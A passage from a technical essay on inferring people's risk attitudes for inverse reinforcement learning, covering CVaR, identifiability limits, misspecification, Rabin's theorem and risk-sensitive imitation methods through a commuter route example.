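The difference matters when a machine chooses roads for the driver. If the driver is cautious, the machine should take the sure road. If the driver has only misjudged the odds, a machine that has the true odds should take the risky road, as the driver would if better informed. If a jam feels like 55 minutes or more because the driver would miss a meeting, the machine should take the sure road on workdays and the risky one on Sundays.

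This ambiguity is inherent in coherent risk measures, because a risk envelope can reflect either caution or doubt about the odds. A driver with α = 0.5 who believes the true odds and a risk-neutral driver who believes jams happen one day in five both value the risky road at 13 minutes. Singh and colleagues treat this overlap as an advantage. Their demonstrator knows which disturbances can occur but not how likely they are. The inferred envelope is enough to predict what the person will do in similar conditions, but not to decide whether better information should change that behavior.

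### Choices that would tell them apart

Suppose an experimenter tells the driver that the risky road jams on one morning in ten, and the driver believes it. This fixes p at 0.1. If the driver still takes the sure road, pessimism can't explain the choice, but caution or a dislike of jams still could.

The next step is a gamble that does not involve the jam, on a third road that takes 5 or 15 minutes with equal probability. For any α of at least 0.5, this road's CVaR is 5 + 5/α minutes. A driver who prefers a guaranteed 12 minutes to this road, but prefers the road to a guaranteed 13, has an α between 0.625 and about 0.714.

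Now that the experimenter has limits on α, they can work out K, which measures how bad the jam feels to the driver, by returning to the original risky road and varying the sure road's travel time. Suppose the driver prefers a guaranteed 14 minutes to the risky road, but prefers the risky road to a guaranteed 15. Then 0.1 × (K − 5)/α lies between 9 and 10, and the limits on α put K between about 61 and 76. This driver is cautious and also dislikes the 45-minute jam more than its length would suggest.

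The calculation assumes that the driver applies the same α to a ten-minute delay and to a jam. This may not hold, because among the students Tversky and Kahneman tested, caution in one kind of gamble poorly predicted caution in another. If α is lower for jams than for short delays, the experimenter will mistake the extra caution for a stronger dislike of jams (a higher K). No choice involving the jam can separate the two explanations, because K and α always appear together in such choices.

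### When the demonstrator may be irrational

So far the driver has chosen consistently, given some belief, felt cost and risk attitude, but people also make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer about someone whose degree of rationality is unknown. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, and has to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

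Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof is that for any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward. Observing the person in more environments can reduce the ambiguity in utility learning, but it need not reduce this ambiguity, because a suitable planner exists for whatever the person does in them.

The potential harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that any policy a machine might follow has, under some reward function, a regret of at least half the maximum. Regret is the return the machine loses by not following the best policy for that reward function, and the maximum is over all policies and reward functions. Human behaviour alone can't rule out the reward function that gives this regret.

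A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They found three absurd explanations that come close to the minimum. For the driver, these would be:

- The driver wants nothing at all, and takes the sure road by fixed habit.
- The driver's only wish is to do exactly what they do.
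- The driver wishes to do anything else, and always takes the action they want least.

Each of these needs little more code than a description of the behaviour itself. The correct explanation also has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. A driver who wants short, predictable journeys and plans well will take the same roads as a driver who wants long, unpredictable ones and plans to get as little as possible of what they want. In symbols, the negative of a planner P is defined by (−P)(R) = P(−R), so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. The reversal adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's goals from their opposite.

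Part of the argument rests on what is only a conjecture, that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need. But a long explanation can still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour, if behaviour really arises from something like goals and biases. The same reasoning would count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, because "whatever happened, happened" is always a possible law. A defender can answer that physicists mostly need predictions, which the absurd explanations provide as well as the true one, whereas a machine that serves someone has to identify which part of the explanation is the goal. The mirror-image argument doesn't depend on the conjecture.

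Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about goals or rationality that observation can't supply. One example is that people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, which would rule out the mirror image. The learner needs a further assumption to tell whether caution is part of the reward, which a machine should respect, or a bias in the planner, which the machine might correct. Asking people which it is may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices contradict expected utility theory. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

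A modest assumption about rationality can achieve a lot, however. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues combine several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how much expected reward that person gives up. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set. It certainly shrinks the set if

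ε < m / n,

where ε is the new person's limit, m is the share of their time that they spend on combinations of state and action that nobody had visited, and n is the number of combinations already visited. (Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to add up to 1.) If earlier demonstrators covered 100 combinations and the newcomer spends a fifth of their time on new ones, the limit must be below 0.002. Kim and colleagues also proved that sufficiently varied demonstrators can reveal the right set of rewards even if none of them is close to optimal.

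The declared limits are normative assumptions, and the guarantees depend on those limits not excluding the true reward. The method also counts caution as a shortfall. Our driver's sure road takes a minute longer on average, so if the limit is at least a minute per trip, minimizing average travel time remains a possible goal. The learner would then treat the driver's refusal to gamble as a tolerable error and would not copy it.

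### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

In practice, most learners use a simple model of how people act and assume it is close enough. The earlier formula shows what can go wrong if that model omits caution. Suppose a driver with α = 0.2 knows the true odds and judges a jam at its actual 45 minutes. This driver is indifferent between the risky road and a guaranteed 25 minutes. A learner that assumes α = 1 has to attribute this to how bad a jam feels, so it solves 0.1 × (K − 5) = 20 and infers that a jam feels like 205 minutes. If the only remaining routes are a certain 45-minute jam and a certain 100-minute detour, the learner will take the detour. The driver would sit in the jam, because caution doesn't affect a choice between certain outcomes.

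Here the size of the error depends smoothly on the size of the mistake. A learner that assumed α = 0.22 would put the felt cost at 49 minutes, which is close to 45. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked whether this holds in general. A behavioural model, in their framework, is a function from rewards to policies. The demonstrator follows the true model g, the learner assumes a model f, and the learner settles on a reward R̂ for which

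f(R̂) = g(R*),

where R* is the true reward. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to g if R̂ is always within a distance ε of R*, along with some technical conditions. Their distance runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They derived exact conditions for robustness, and concluded that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward.

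This can happen when a person only slightly prefers one option. Under the exponential noise rule, someone who slightly prefers road A might take it on 51% of mornings, and someone who slightly prefers road B might take A on 49%. Their behaviour is almost identical, but their rewards are opposites, at a distance of 1. If a habit missing from the model, such as staying in the left lane, makes the person who prefers B take A on 51% of mornings instead of 49%, the learner infers the reverse of that person's preference. The mistake does little harm on these two roads, but it could do far more if the learner then applied the reward where more was at stake.

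In a longer paper from the same year, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate include risk neutrality among the standard assumptions that people often violate. They don't expect any model to be completely accurate, but they cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models led to smaller ones. Adding risk attitudes to a model is therefore likely to help on average, but isn't guaranteed to.

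### Recovering beliefs as well as preferences

Economists have worked on a similar problem for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice, the study of how people choose among a few options repeatedly over time. Rawat and Rust explain why behaviour alone can't reveal both preferences and beliefs. Under the exponential noise rule, the relative frequency of two actions reveals only the difference between their values:

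log[ π(a | s) / π(a′ | s) ] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

If the driver takes road A on 73% of mornings, the difference is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. From that single number, we have to infer both the driver's beliefs about the two roads and how much they dislike delay. The mismatch is worse in larger problems. With ten states and three actions, a policy contains 20 independent numbers, but the beliefs about what each action leads to contain 270, not counting rewards.

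Economic models can also explain behaviour by rewarding whatever a person does, as with the driver whose only wish is to do what they do. Setting the reward for each action to log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, always fits the observed behaviour perfectly. But these rewards stop predicting behaviour when the environment changes, because they mix what the person wants with what they expected to happen next.

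Rawat and Rust describe several assumptions that make the problem solvable:

- **Rational expectations.** The observer assumes that people's beliefs match the true frequencies, and estimates those from data.
- **A known reward.** Anderson and colleagues studied professional tennis players, assuming that a server wants only to win the game. From the direction of the serves, and with some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how the players thought each direction affected their chances.
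- **An anchor action.** The observer knows the reward for one action in every state, such as zero for leaving, and measures the other rewards against it. The observer must know the beliefs too.
- **Several environments.** If the same person acts under two sufficiently different sets of known transition probabilities, their behaviour reveals the rewards up to a constant.

All four assume that people maximise expected reward, so none of them separates caution from goals and beliefs. The tennis study avoids the difficulty because a game has only two outcomes. Any player who prefers winning to losing should maximise the probability of winning, whatever the shape of their utility curve. Researchers can therefore infer players' beliefs from their serves without knowing their risk attitudes, but can't infer the risk attitudes themselves.

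The assumption of rational expectations would help most in the two-road example, since it sets p at 0.1. It is reasonable for events that a commuter experiences every week, but much less so for rare disasters, whose frequency neither the demonstrator nor the observer has had much chance to learn.

However, Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same for every reward that fits the demonstrations. An observer who wants only such a prediction does not need to resolve the ambiguity.

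### Caution as a means to something else

A person can also act cautiously without disliking risk at all. A gambler who wants only the highest average winnings will avoid a good bet if losing it would mean leaving the table, because that would forfeit all the good bets to come. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, worked out when this happens. Their agent adds up rewards without any penalty for risk, but it has a budget that rises and falls with those rewards, and the task ends if the budget reaches zero. The value of having a budget b at step t is

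v(b, t) = E[ max(−b, R) ] + E[ v(b′, t + 1) ],

where R is the next reward and b′ is the budget that it leaves, with v = 0 once the budget is gone. The agent can't lose more than it has, so the first term encourages gambling. The second term encourages survival.

Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the patience of the person it is helping. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one:

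| Action | Possible rewards | Average | Average if losses stop at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the very detailed answer because it is less likely to lead to a bad outcome. Either bad outcome would end the conversation and lose the assistant only its remaining 10, so the −100 matters only to the user. With the same low budget and a long conversation ahead, the assistant asks for more detail, since even a 5% chance of being cut off puts many future rewards at risk. In the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the agent stops taking the risky action at some horizon between 100 and 200 rounds. Once the budget is comfortably above 20, an ordinary disappointment would not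 end the conversation, so the assistant gives the moderate answer, which has the highest average.

An observer who didn't know about the budget could conclude from these choices that the assistant was risk seeking, risk averse or risk neutral, although its goal never changed. Savers, firms and foraging animals face similar limits. A machine that copied a poor person's caution as if it were a fixed preference would be needlessly cautious when it had ample reserves.

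Changing how much of the task remains is a better way to identify caution that only protects future opportunities than varying the budget. Varying the budget isn't enough, because ordinary risk aversion can also fade as people become richer. On the last round, a person with a fixed dislike of risk is still cautious, but someone who was only protecting future opportunities no longer has a reason to be. That person may even become reckless if other people bear any loss beyond the budget. Making the worst possible loss larger would not restrain them, because they never lose more than the budget themselves.

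### From everyday stakes to catastrophic ones

It is harder to predict how people would weigh outcomes far worse than any they have faced. As in utility learning, we cannot infer from choices the utility of outcomes that no option could produce. If a 45-minute jam is the worst that can happen on the driver's ordinary mornings, the utility of a fatal crash could be any number below the jam's.

A later decision can depend entirely on that number. Suppose a machine has to choose between two roads that are identical except that one is a minute quicker and carries an extra one-in-a-million chance of a crash. A risk-neutral machine should take the slower road if a crash is worse for the driver than losing a million minutes, or about two years. Unlimited data on jams wouldn't show whether a crash is that bad for the driver.

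A learner might instead assume that utility follows a smooth curve and extend the curve beyond the data. Rabin's theorem, published in 2000, shows how badly this can go. Take someone who, at any level of wealth, turns down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110. If U is a concave utility function of wealth, each refusal at wealth w means that

U(w + 110) − U(w) ≤ U(w) − U(w − 100).

Because the curve flattens as wealth rises, its slope at w + 110 is at most 100/110, or 10/11, of its slope at w − 100. An extra dollar therefore loses at least an eleventh of its value with every $210 of additional wealth.

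The effect compounds quickly. If the slope at the person's present wealth is 1, no gain, however large, can add more than 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310 units of utility. The slope rises by at least a tenth with every $210 lost, so a loss of $1,680 (eight such steps) lowers utility by at least 210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷), or about 2,401 units. The person would therefore reject a bet with even chances of losing $1,680 and winning any sum, however large. Rabin's sharper calculation reduces the loss to $1,000.

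Hardly anyone is that cautious, so a curve of this kind can't be why people turn down the small bet. Singh and colleagues cite the theorem as an argument against exponential utility, which has long been a popular way to model risk attitudes. Under exponential utility, wealth has no effect on choices, so a learner that observes a person refuse a bet once infers that the person would refuse it at every level of wealth, which is the assumption Rabin's argument relies on.

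Economists disagree about how far the problem extends. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarises a reply by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who argued that the problem affects utility of wealth but not utility of income. If the curve applies to the gain or loss from each gamble, refusing the small bet restricts the curve only at −$100, $0 and $110. This removes the absurd conclusion, but it also prevents inferences from small bets to large ones. Giving up expected utility does not necessarily solve the problem either. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to general alternatives.

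Coherent risk measures can fail in the opposite direction. Because of positive homogeneity, the size of the stakes never changes a decision. A person with α = 0.9 also refuses the toss between losing $100 and gaining $110. The CVaR of losing L or gaining G on a coin toss is (0.5L − 0.4G)/0.9, so this person accepts whenever G is more than 1.25 times L, at any scale. The two models agree about the small bet but not about larger ones:

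| Coin toss | Concave utility of wealth | CVaR at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lose $100 or gain $110 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Lose $2,000 or gain $1 million | Refuse | Accept |
| Lose $1 million or gain $1.3 million | Refuse | Accept |

Many people would accept the $2,000 bet and refuse the million-dollar one, and neither model allows for that. A designer could fix the coherent measure by letting the cost function K grow faster than the money, so that losing $1 million is far more than a thousand times as bad as losing $1,000. But this puts all the extra caution into K, and the learner still needs evidence about K at stakes the demonstrator never faced.

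### Disasters that are possible but rarely happen

People face some catastrophic risks every day and respond to them. If a crash happens once in 10,000 trips, a dataset of 1,000 trips has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one. A learner that had to see a crash before it could learn to avoid one would usually learn nothing from such a dataset.

Although no crash occurred, the dataset still provides information about one because it contains 1,000 decisions by a driver who knew that a crash was possible. Suppose the driver always takes a route that is one minute longer but has no risk of a crash. The inequality then requires p(K − c)/α to exceed 1, and if the driver believes the true odds, (K − c)/α must be more than 10,000 minutes, or about a week.

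We can infer much less from the choice if we don't know the driver's beliefs. A thousand trips on the dangerous route without a crash would be reasonably compatible with any crash probability from zero up to about 3 in 1,000, since even at that rate there is a 5% chance of no crashes. A driver who believed the higher figure would give up the same minute if (K − c)/α were only a little over 333 minutes. How much the driver must mind a crash to make this choice therefore varies by a factor of 30, depending on a belief that experience has hardly tested. Reliable accident statistics could narrow the range if the driver knew and believed them.

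We can infer even less from behaviour about dangers that the demonstrator has never considered. The driver acts as if p were zero for such a danger, so p(K − c)/α is zero too. They take the quicker road regardless of how cautious they are or how terrible the outcome would be.

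## Tests on simulated demonstrators

Researchers often begin with simulated demonstrators, programs that act on a risk attitude chosen by the experimenter. The experimenter can then check a learner's estimate against the true α, which is unknown for a real driver. A simulation can also supply any number of demonstrations, including accidents that nobody would allow on a real road.

A drawback of simulated demonstrators is that they usually follow the same model that the learner fits. If a program weighs losses by a prospect-theory curve, its attitude to risk is easy to recover with a learner that searches for such curves. Success shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but it is no evidence that people satisfy them. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't recover an attitude to risk from a demonstrator that fits its assumptions is unlikely to recover one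 from people.

### Passing surprises through a curve

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, built their demonstrators from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from each action in each state. After every step it computes a surprise,

y = r + β max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

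where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and β is the discount factor. An ordinary agent then moves Q(s, a) a little in the direction of y, so its estimates settle where the average surprise is zero. The agents in this experiment first pass y through a curve v, so their estimates settle where E[v(y)] = 0. The main choice of v has the shape from prospect theory:

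v(y) = k₊ y^ζ₊ for good surprises, and v(y) = −k₋ (−y)^ζ₋ for bad ones.

On the two roads, suppose that both exponents are 1, k₊ is 1 and k₋ is 2.25, which is Tversky and Kahneman's figure for losses. The value of road B then solves

0.9 × (−5 − Q) + 2.25 × 0.1 × (−45 − Q) = 0,

which gives Q = −13. The agent treats B like a certain journey of 13 minutes and prefers A. Any k₋ above about 1.29 would have the same effect.

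In the earlier prospect-theory example, the driver's choice depended on whether the reference point was 10 minutes or zero. Here the reference point is assumed to be what the agent has come to expect, which removes that ambiguity. The curve also applies to each surprise separately, not to the running total. The agent therefore acts the same way at a junction whether the trip has gone well or badly so far, unlike most of the 15 people in the utility-learning study.

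The demonstrator follows the exponential noise rule with Q(s, a) multiplied by η, so a larger η means fewer lapses. The learner knows the rewards, the transition probabilities, β and η, and has to find the curve. It proceeds as follows:

1. Guess the parameters k₊, k₋, ζ₊ and ζ₋.
2. Compute the Q-values that an agent with this curve would settle on.
3. Compute how probable the demonstrated actions are under those values.
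4. Adjust the parameters in the direction that raises this probability fastest, and repeat until it stops improving.

The last step is the difficult one because a small change to the curve changes every Q-value. Ratliff and Mazumdar proved that the required gradient exists almost everywhere and that a repeated update, similar to Q-learning, can compute it. The proof requires a curve with no infinitely steep points, but the prospect-theory curve is infinitely steep at zero when its exponents are below 1, so they also introduced a slightly smoothed version. Because the search can get stuck at a poor answer, they ran it from five random starting points and kept the best result.

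### A grid and a taxi queue

The first test used a grid world, a standard toy problem in which an agent moves between squares, here in any of eight directions. The agent moves in the intended direction 93% of the time and in each of the other seven 1% of the time. The reward is 1 on a green square and −1 on a black square, and the agent cannot leave either once it enters. The reward is −0.1 on dark grey squares and 0.1 on all others. Different curves led to five different routes. One agent sought risk when it stood to gain, and the most cautious agents had a k₋ five times their k₊.

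Given 1,000 runs of each agent, the learner always reproduced that agent's most likely route. Averaged over the grid, it put 1.5% to 4.7% of its probability on the wrong moves when both agent and learner used the prospect-theory curve, and 1.0% to 1.3% when both used the smoothed version. The error was at most about 0.2% with an exponential curve, which has a single parameter.

These figures measure errors in behaviour, not in the inferred risk attitude. For the exponential curve, Ratliff and Mazumdar report that the learned curve coincided with the true one. For the prospect-theory curves, they report only how closely the policies matched. The learner could not have recovered all four parameters from any amount of data, because multiplying k₊ and k₋ by the same number leaves the solution of E[v(y)] = 0 unchanged. At best, it could find the ratio of k₊ to k₋.

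In another test, the fitted curve was of the wrong kind, which is closer to the situation with people. The demonstrator was cautious about gains, took risks over losses, and weighed losses twice as heavily as gains. An exponential curve can't represent this combination because it bends the same way everywhere. With 10,000 runs, its error was 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for the right kind of curve. The learned policy still followed the demonstrator's most likely route, so checking only the route would not have revealed that the inferred attitude to risk was wrong.

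Quadrupling the number of runs roughly halved the error, which is about the rate that theory predicts. The guarantee behind that rate applies to each state separately and is weakest for states the demonstrator seldom visits, which for a cautious demonstrator are likely to include the squares next to danger.

In the second test, a ride-sharing passenger sees the current price multiplier (1.0, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2) and either takes the ride or waits for a better price. At the next step, a multiplier of 1.0 has an 88% chance of staying the same, while a multiplier of 2.2 has a 55% chance of staying the same and a 9% chance of dropping straight to 1.0. Passengers who wait too long have to take the ride at the current price.

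Ratliff and Mazumdar used real data for the prices and travel times: Uber's base fares, surge prices recorded every three minutes in late November 2016, and travel-time statistics for one trip across Washington, D.C., at 5 a.m. They simulated the passengers, making up how much a passenger values the ride, how fast that value falls with waiting, and how the passenger feels about gains and losses. The learner's errors were again small, at 0.6% to 1.3% for prospect-theory passengers and about 0.1% for exponential ones. Passengers with stronger loss aversion were more likely to take the ride, and the learned policies showed the same pattern.

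Although the simulation used real Uber data, it understated the risk of a long trip. Uber's figures put the trip at between 26 and 60 minutes, but the simulation drew travel times from a bell curve centred on about 40 minutes with a standard deviation of 100 seconds. An hour-long trip is more than twelve standard deviations from the centre, so the simulated passengers faced uncertain prices but practically no chance of a very long journey.

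In the journal version, *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ratliff and Mazumdar drop the ride-sharing test and keep the grid. They leave estimating the reference point to future work and again assume that the learner knows η. The second assumption matters a good deal, because a driver with k₋ = 2.25 and η = 1 takes road A on about 95% of mornings, and so does a less cautious driver with k₋ = 1.5 and η = 4.2, who lapses less often. Choices between two sure roads would distinguish these drivers, since only η affects those choices.

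### Learning how rewards vary

In those tests the learner knew the rewards. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) studies the harder case where the learner doesn't know them. It also allows the reward for the same action to vary each time, as it might for a robot that handles fragile objects. The learner tries to infer the whole distribution of rewards from a fixed set of recordings.

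Ordinary IRL looks for rewards under which the demonstrator's average return is at least as high as the learner's. Wu and colleagues require a stronger condition from economics, first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution of returns dominates another if, for every threshold z, it is no more likely to produce a return at or below z. Anyone who prefers higher returns to lower ones will like the dominating distribution at least as much as the other, whatever their attitude to risk. For example, a road that takes 45 minutes one day in twenty and 5 minutes otherwise dominates road B, which takes 45 minutes one day in ten. Neither road A nor road B dominates the other, because B is usually quicker but sometimes much slower.

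The learner measures how far the demonstrator falls short of dominance by

∫ max( F_D(z) − F_L(z), 0 ) dz,

where F_D(z) and F_L(z) are the probabilities that the demonstrator's and the learner's returns are at most z. If the demonstrator takes A and the learner takes B, the shortfall is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 minutes, because B is five minutes quicker nine times in ten.

Training alternates between two main steps. In one, the learner adjusts its estimated reward distributions to reduce the shortfall, without moving too far from a prior guess. In the other, it improves its own policy under those estimates. Ideally, the second step would focus on the parts of the distribution where dominance fails, but Wu and colleagues found this intractable, so they choose a risk measure beforehand. In the main experiments, they use CVaR at α = 0.05 for every demonstrator.

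This choice limits what the method can reveal about caution. Suppose a reward follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of its worst fraction α is

μ − cσ,

where c is about 2.06 at α = 0.05 and about 0.80 at α = 0.5. Even if the learner knows μ, a demonstrator's reluctance to seek this reward reveals only the product cσ. If the demonstrator's α is really 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.05, it will infer a σ only about 39% as large as the true one. The learner obtains the spread of rewards by assuming a level of caution, so it can't also learn the caution. Wu and colleagues leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work, and they don't claim that the method recovers a unique true reward.

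Their simplest test was a grid of 25 squares with two goals. One goal gave a reliable reward, and the other gave a random reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A cautious simulated agent went to the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. From these ten runs, the learner found both goals and detected the variance at the risky one. A Bayesian method that matches only average returns missed the variance and inferred a high reward in a corner where there was none. However, the agent's choices would also be consistent with the risky goal having a lower average reward, so the estimate of the variance depends on the assumption that the agent was cautious.

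The second test used data from an earlier experiment on real mice. Markowitz and colleagues had filmed the mice freely exploring an arena and recorded their dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. Wu and colleagues took 159 sequences of behaviours such as sniffing and grooming, inferred the rewards from the behaviour alone, and compared them with the dopamine. The average inferred reward correlated with average dopamine at around 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation. The inferred distributions were also closer in shape to the dopamine distributions than the Bayesian method's were. The dopamine recordings can partly validate the inferred rewards, but there is no data to test whether mice have an α of 0.05.

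One test used simulated robots that had rare accidents. A running robot called the half-cheetah had a 10% chance of losing 70 points whenever it went too fast, and two others risked similar penalties when they leaned too far. The demonstrators were programs trained to maximise CVaR, and each learner received ten demonstrations. The table gives average returns.

| | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
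|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |
| Distributional IRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Copying actions directly | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE, a risk-neutral method | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |

Distributional IRL came close to the demonstrators or slightly exceeded them, but it was given the right kind of risk measure. Wu and colleagues also varied that measure on the half-cheetah. The average return was about 3,540 with α = 0.05, 3,384 with α = 0.5 and 2,851 with α = 0.9, but only 445 with a strongly risk-seeking measure. They conclude that the method still works with an imperfect measure, as long as the measure isn't too far from the demonstrator's preference.

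This tolerance is useful for imitation, but it makes a high score weak evidence about the demonstrator's α. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.5 changed the half-cheetah's return by about 4%, whereas the same change lowers the figure for road B from 45 minutes to 13. Users also couldn't choose α by comparing these scores, because computing them requires the true reward.

### Copying the results of caution

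A learner may not need to estimate how cautious a demonstrator is if it only has to imitate the demonstrator's cautious behavior. Several methods skip this step, and the early ones build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains one neural network to distinguish the learner's actions from the demonstrator's, and trains the learner to make the two indistinguishable.

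Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) found in *RAIL* that GAIL often produced more runs that scored very badly than the demonstrator did. They added a penalty on CVaR at α = 0.1 and tuned its weight by hand for each of five simulated robots. They applied the penalty "irrespective of the expert's risk preferences", and their demonstrators were neural networks trained on reward functions with no penalty for risk. The added caution therefore compensates for imitation errors and isn't learned from the demonstrator.

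Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let the demonstrator set the standard. Their method, RS-GAIL, minimises the average cost on the condition that

CVaR of the learner's cost ≤ CVaR of the demonstrator's cost.

The learner isn't given the true cost function, so it trains against the candidate on which it does worst compared with the demonstrator. The designer still chooses α. Lacotte and colleagues show that without a condition on CVaR, a learner can closely match how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state and still have a very different CVaR.

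A single CVaR level describes only a small part of a distribution. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) try to match the demonstrator's entire distribution of returns. They mostly assume that the learner knows the reward function. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the total area between the two cumulative distributions. For roads A and B, this distance is 8 minutes (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 35), although their averages differ by only one minute.

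If the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, the average returns differ by at most ε and the CVaRs at level α by at most ε/α. The CVaR bound is reassuring at moderate α but much less so at the small α used to measure rare disasters. For example, if a learner's distribution is within six seconds of the driver's, its CVaR at α = 0.001 could still be off by up to 100 minutes.

As in utility learning, the learner needs to remember past rewards. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, the demonstrator first receives either 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to collect another 1. A demonstrator who collects it only after receiving 0 always finishes with exactly 1. A learner that ignores what it has already earned can match this average by collecting half the time, but it will finish with 0 a quarter of the time and 2 another quarter. RAIL and RS-GAIL both produce learners that don't remember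 past rewards.

Lazzati and Metelli propose two algorithms. Both round the running total of reward to a grid. RS-BC counts how often the demonstrator took each action for each combination of state, step and running total, and copies those frequencies. RS-KT also needs the transition probabilities. It uses the demonstrations only to estimate how often each final total occurs, then computes a policy whose final totals match that distribution as closely as possible. The number of demonstrations required for its guarantee doesn't grow with the number of states or actions.

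The tests used 50 small random problems with five steps each. With 20 demonstrations, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.081 for RS-BC, 0.095 for RS-KT and 0.099 for ordinary copying without memory. With 10,000 demonstrations, RS-BC reached 0.005 and RS-KT reached 0.011, while ordinary copying levelled off at 0.068. Ordinary copying did best when the demonstrators had no memory. In problems with 300 states, RS-BC had an error of 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations. RS-KT's estimate of the demonstrator's distribution was off by 0.008, which guarantees a final error of at most about twice that if the rounding is fine enough and the computation is exact.

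The demonstrators were randomly generated policies, so these experiments tested whether a learner can reproduce a distribution, not caution specifically. Neither algorithm outputs an α or a utility curve, so the result, like copied actions, offers no guidance in a city with different roads. Lazzati and Metelli proved that a manageable number of demonstrations would be enough when the rewards are unknown and the learner knows the transition probabilities, but they have no practical algorithm for that case.

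### What the designer still has to supply

Every method in the table also receives demonstrations. Only the first infers anything about the demonstrator's attitude to risk, and it must be given the rewards to do so.

| Method | Given | Inferred | Set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Rewards and transition probabilities | Curve for good and bad surprises | Type of curve, reference point, η and β |
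| Distributional IRL | Nothing further | Distribution of rewards, and a policy | Risk measure, prior and type of reward distribution |
| Return-distribution matching | Rewards, and for RS-KT also transition probabilities | Policy with similar returns | Size of the rounding grid |
| RAIL | A simulator | Policy | α and the weight on CVaR |
| RS-GAIL | A simulator | Policy with a CVaR no worse than the demonstrator's | α |

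Ratliff and Mazumdar, Wu and colleagues, and Lazzati and Metelli all scored their learners in the environments where the demonstrations took place. A harder test would move the demonstrator and the learner to a new environment, which is easy in a simulation. The driver with k₋ = 2.25 values road B at 13 minutes, and so does a driver who uses CVaR at α = 0.5. A learner that confused the two would make no mistakes on roads A and B. But if a new road takes 5 or 45 minutes with equal probability, the first driver values it at about 33 minutes and the second at 45, so only the first would choose it over a road that always takes 40.

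## Experiments with drivers and with robots

Experiments with people usually test whether a model that includes a risk attitude predicts behaviour better than one that doesn't. This is a weaker test than simulations allow, because nobody knows a real driver's true attitude to risk. The most thorough attempt began with *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017), in which Majumdar, Singh and colleagues developed a method for inferring a risk envelope from a person's actions and tried it on ten people in a driving game. Singh and colleagues later extended the method and built a more realistic game.

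### Cutting down the risk envelope

Someone with a coherent risk measure judges each action by its highest average cost under any distribution in their risk envelope. Suppose a driver is following another car and chooses a gap of u metres. If the car ahead brakes, the ideal gap is 40 metres and the cost is (u − 40)². If it doesn't, the ideal gap is 10 metres and the cost is (u − 10)². The observer knows these costs, but not which braking probabilities the driver considers.

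The driver settles on 22 metres, where the cost is 324 if the leader brakes and 144 if it doesn't. A braking probability q makes 22 metres the best gap only if the reasons for moving closer and for dropping back balance:

q(22 − 40) + (1 − q)(22 − 10) = 0.

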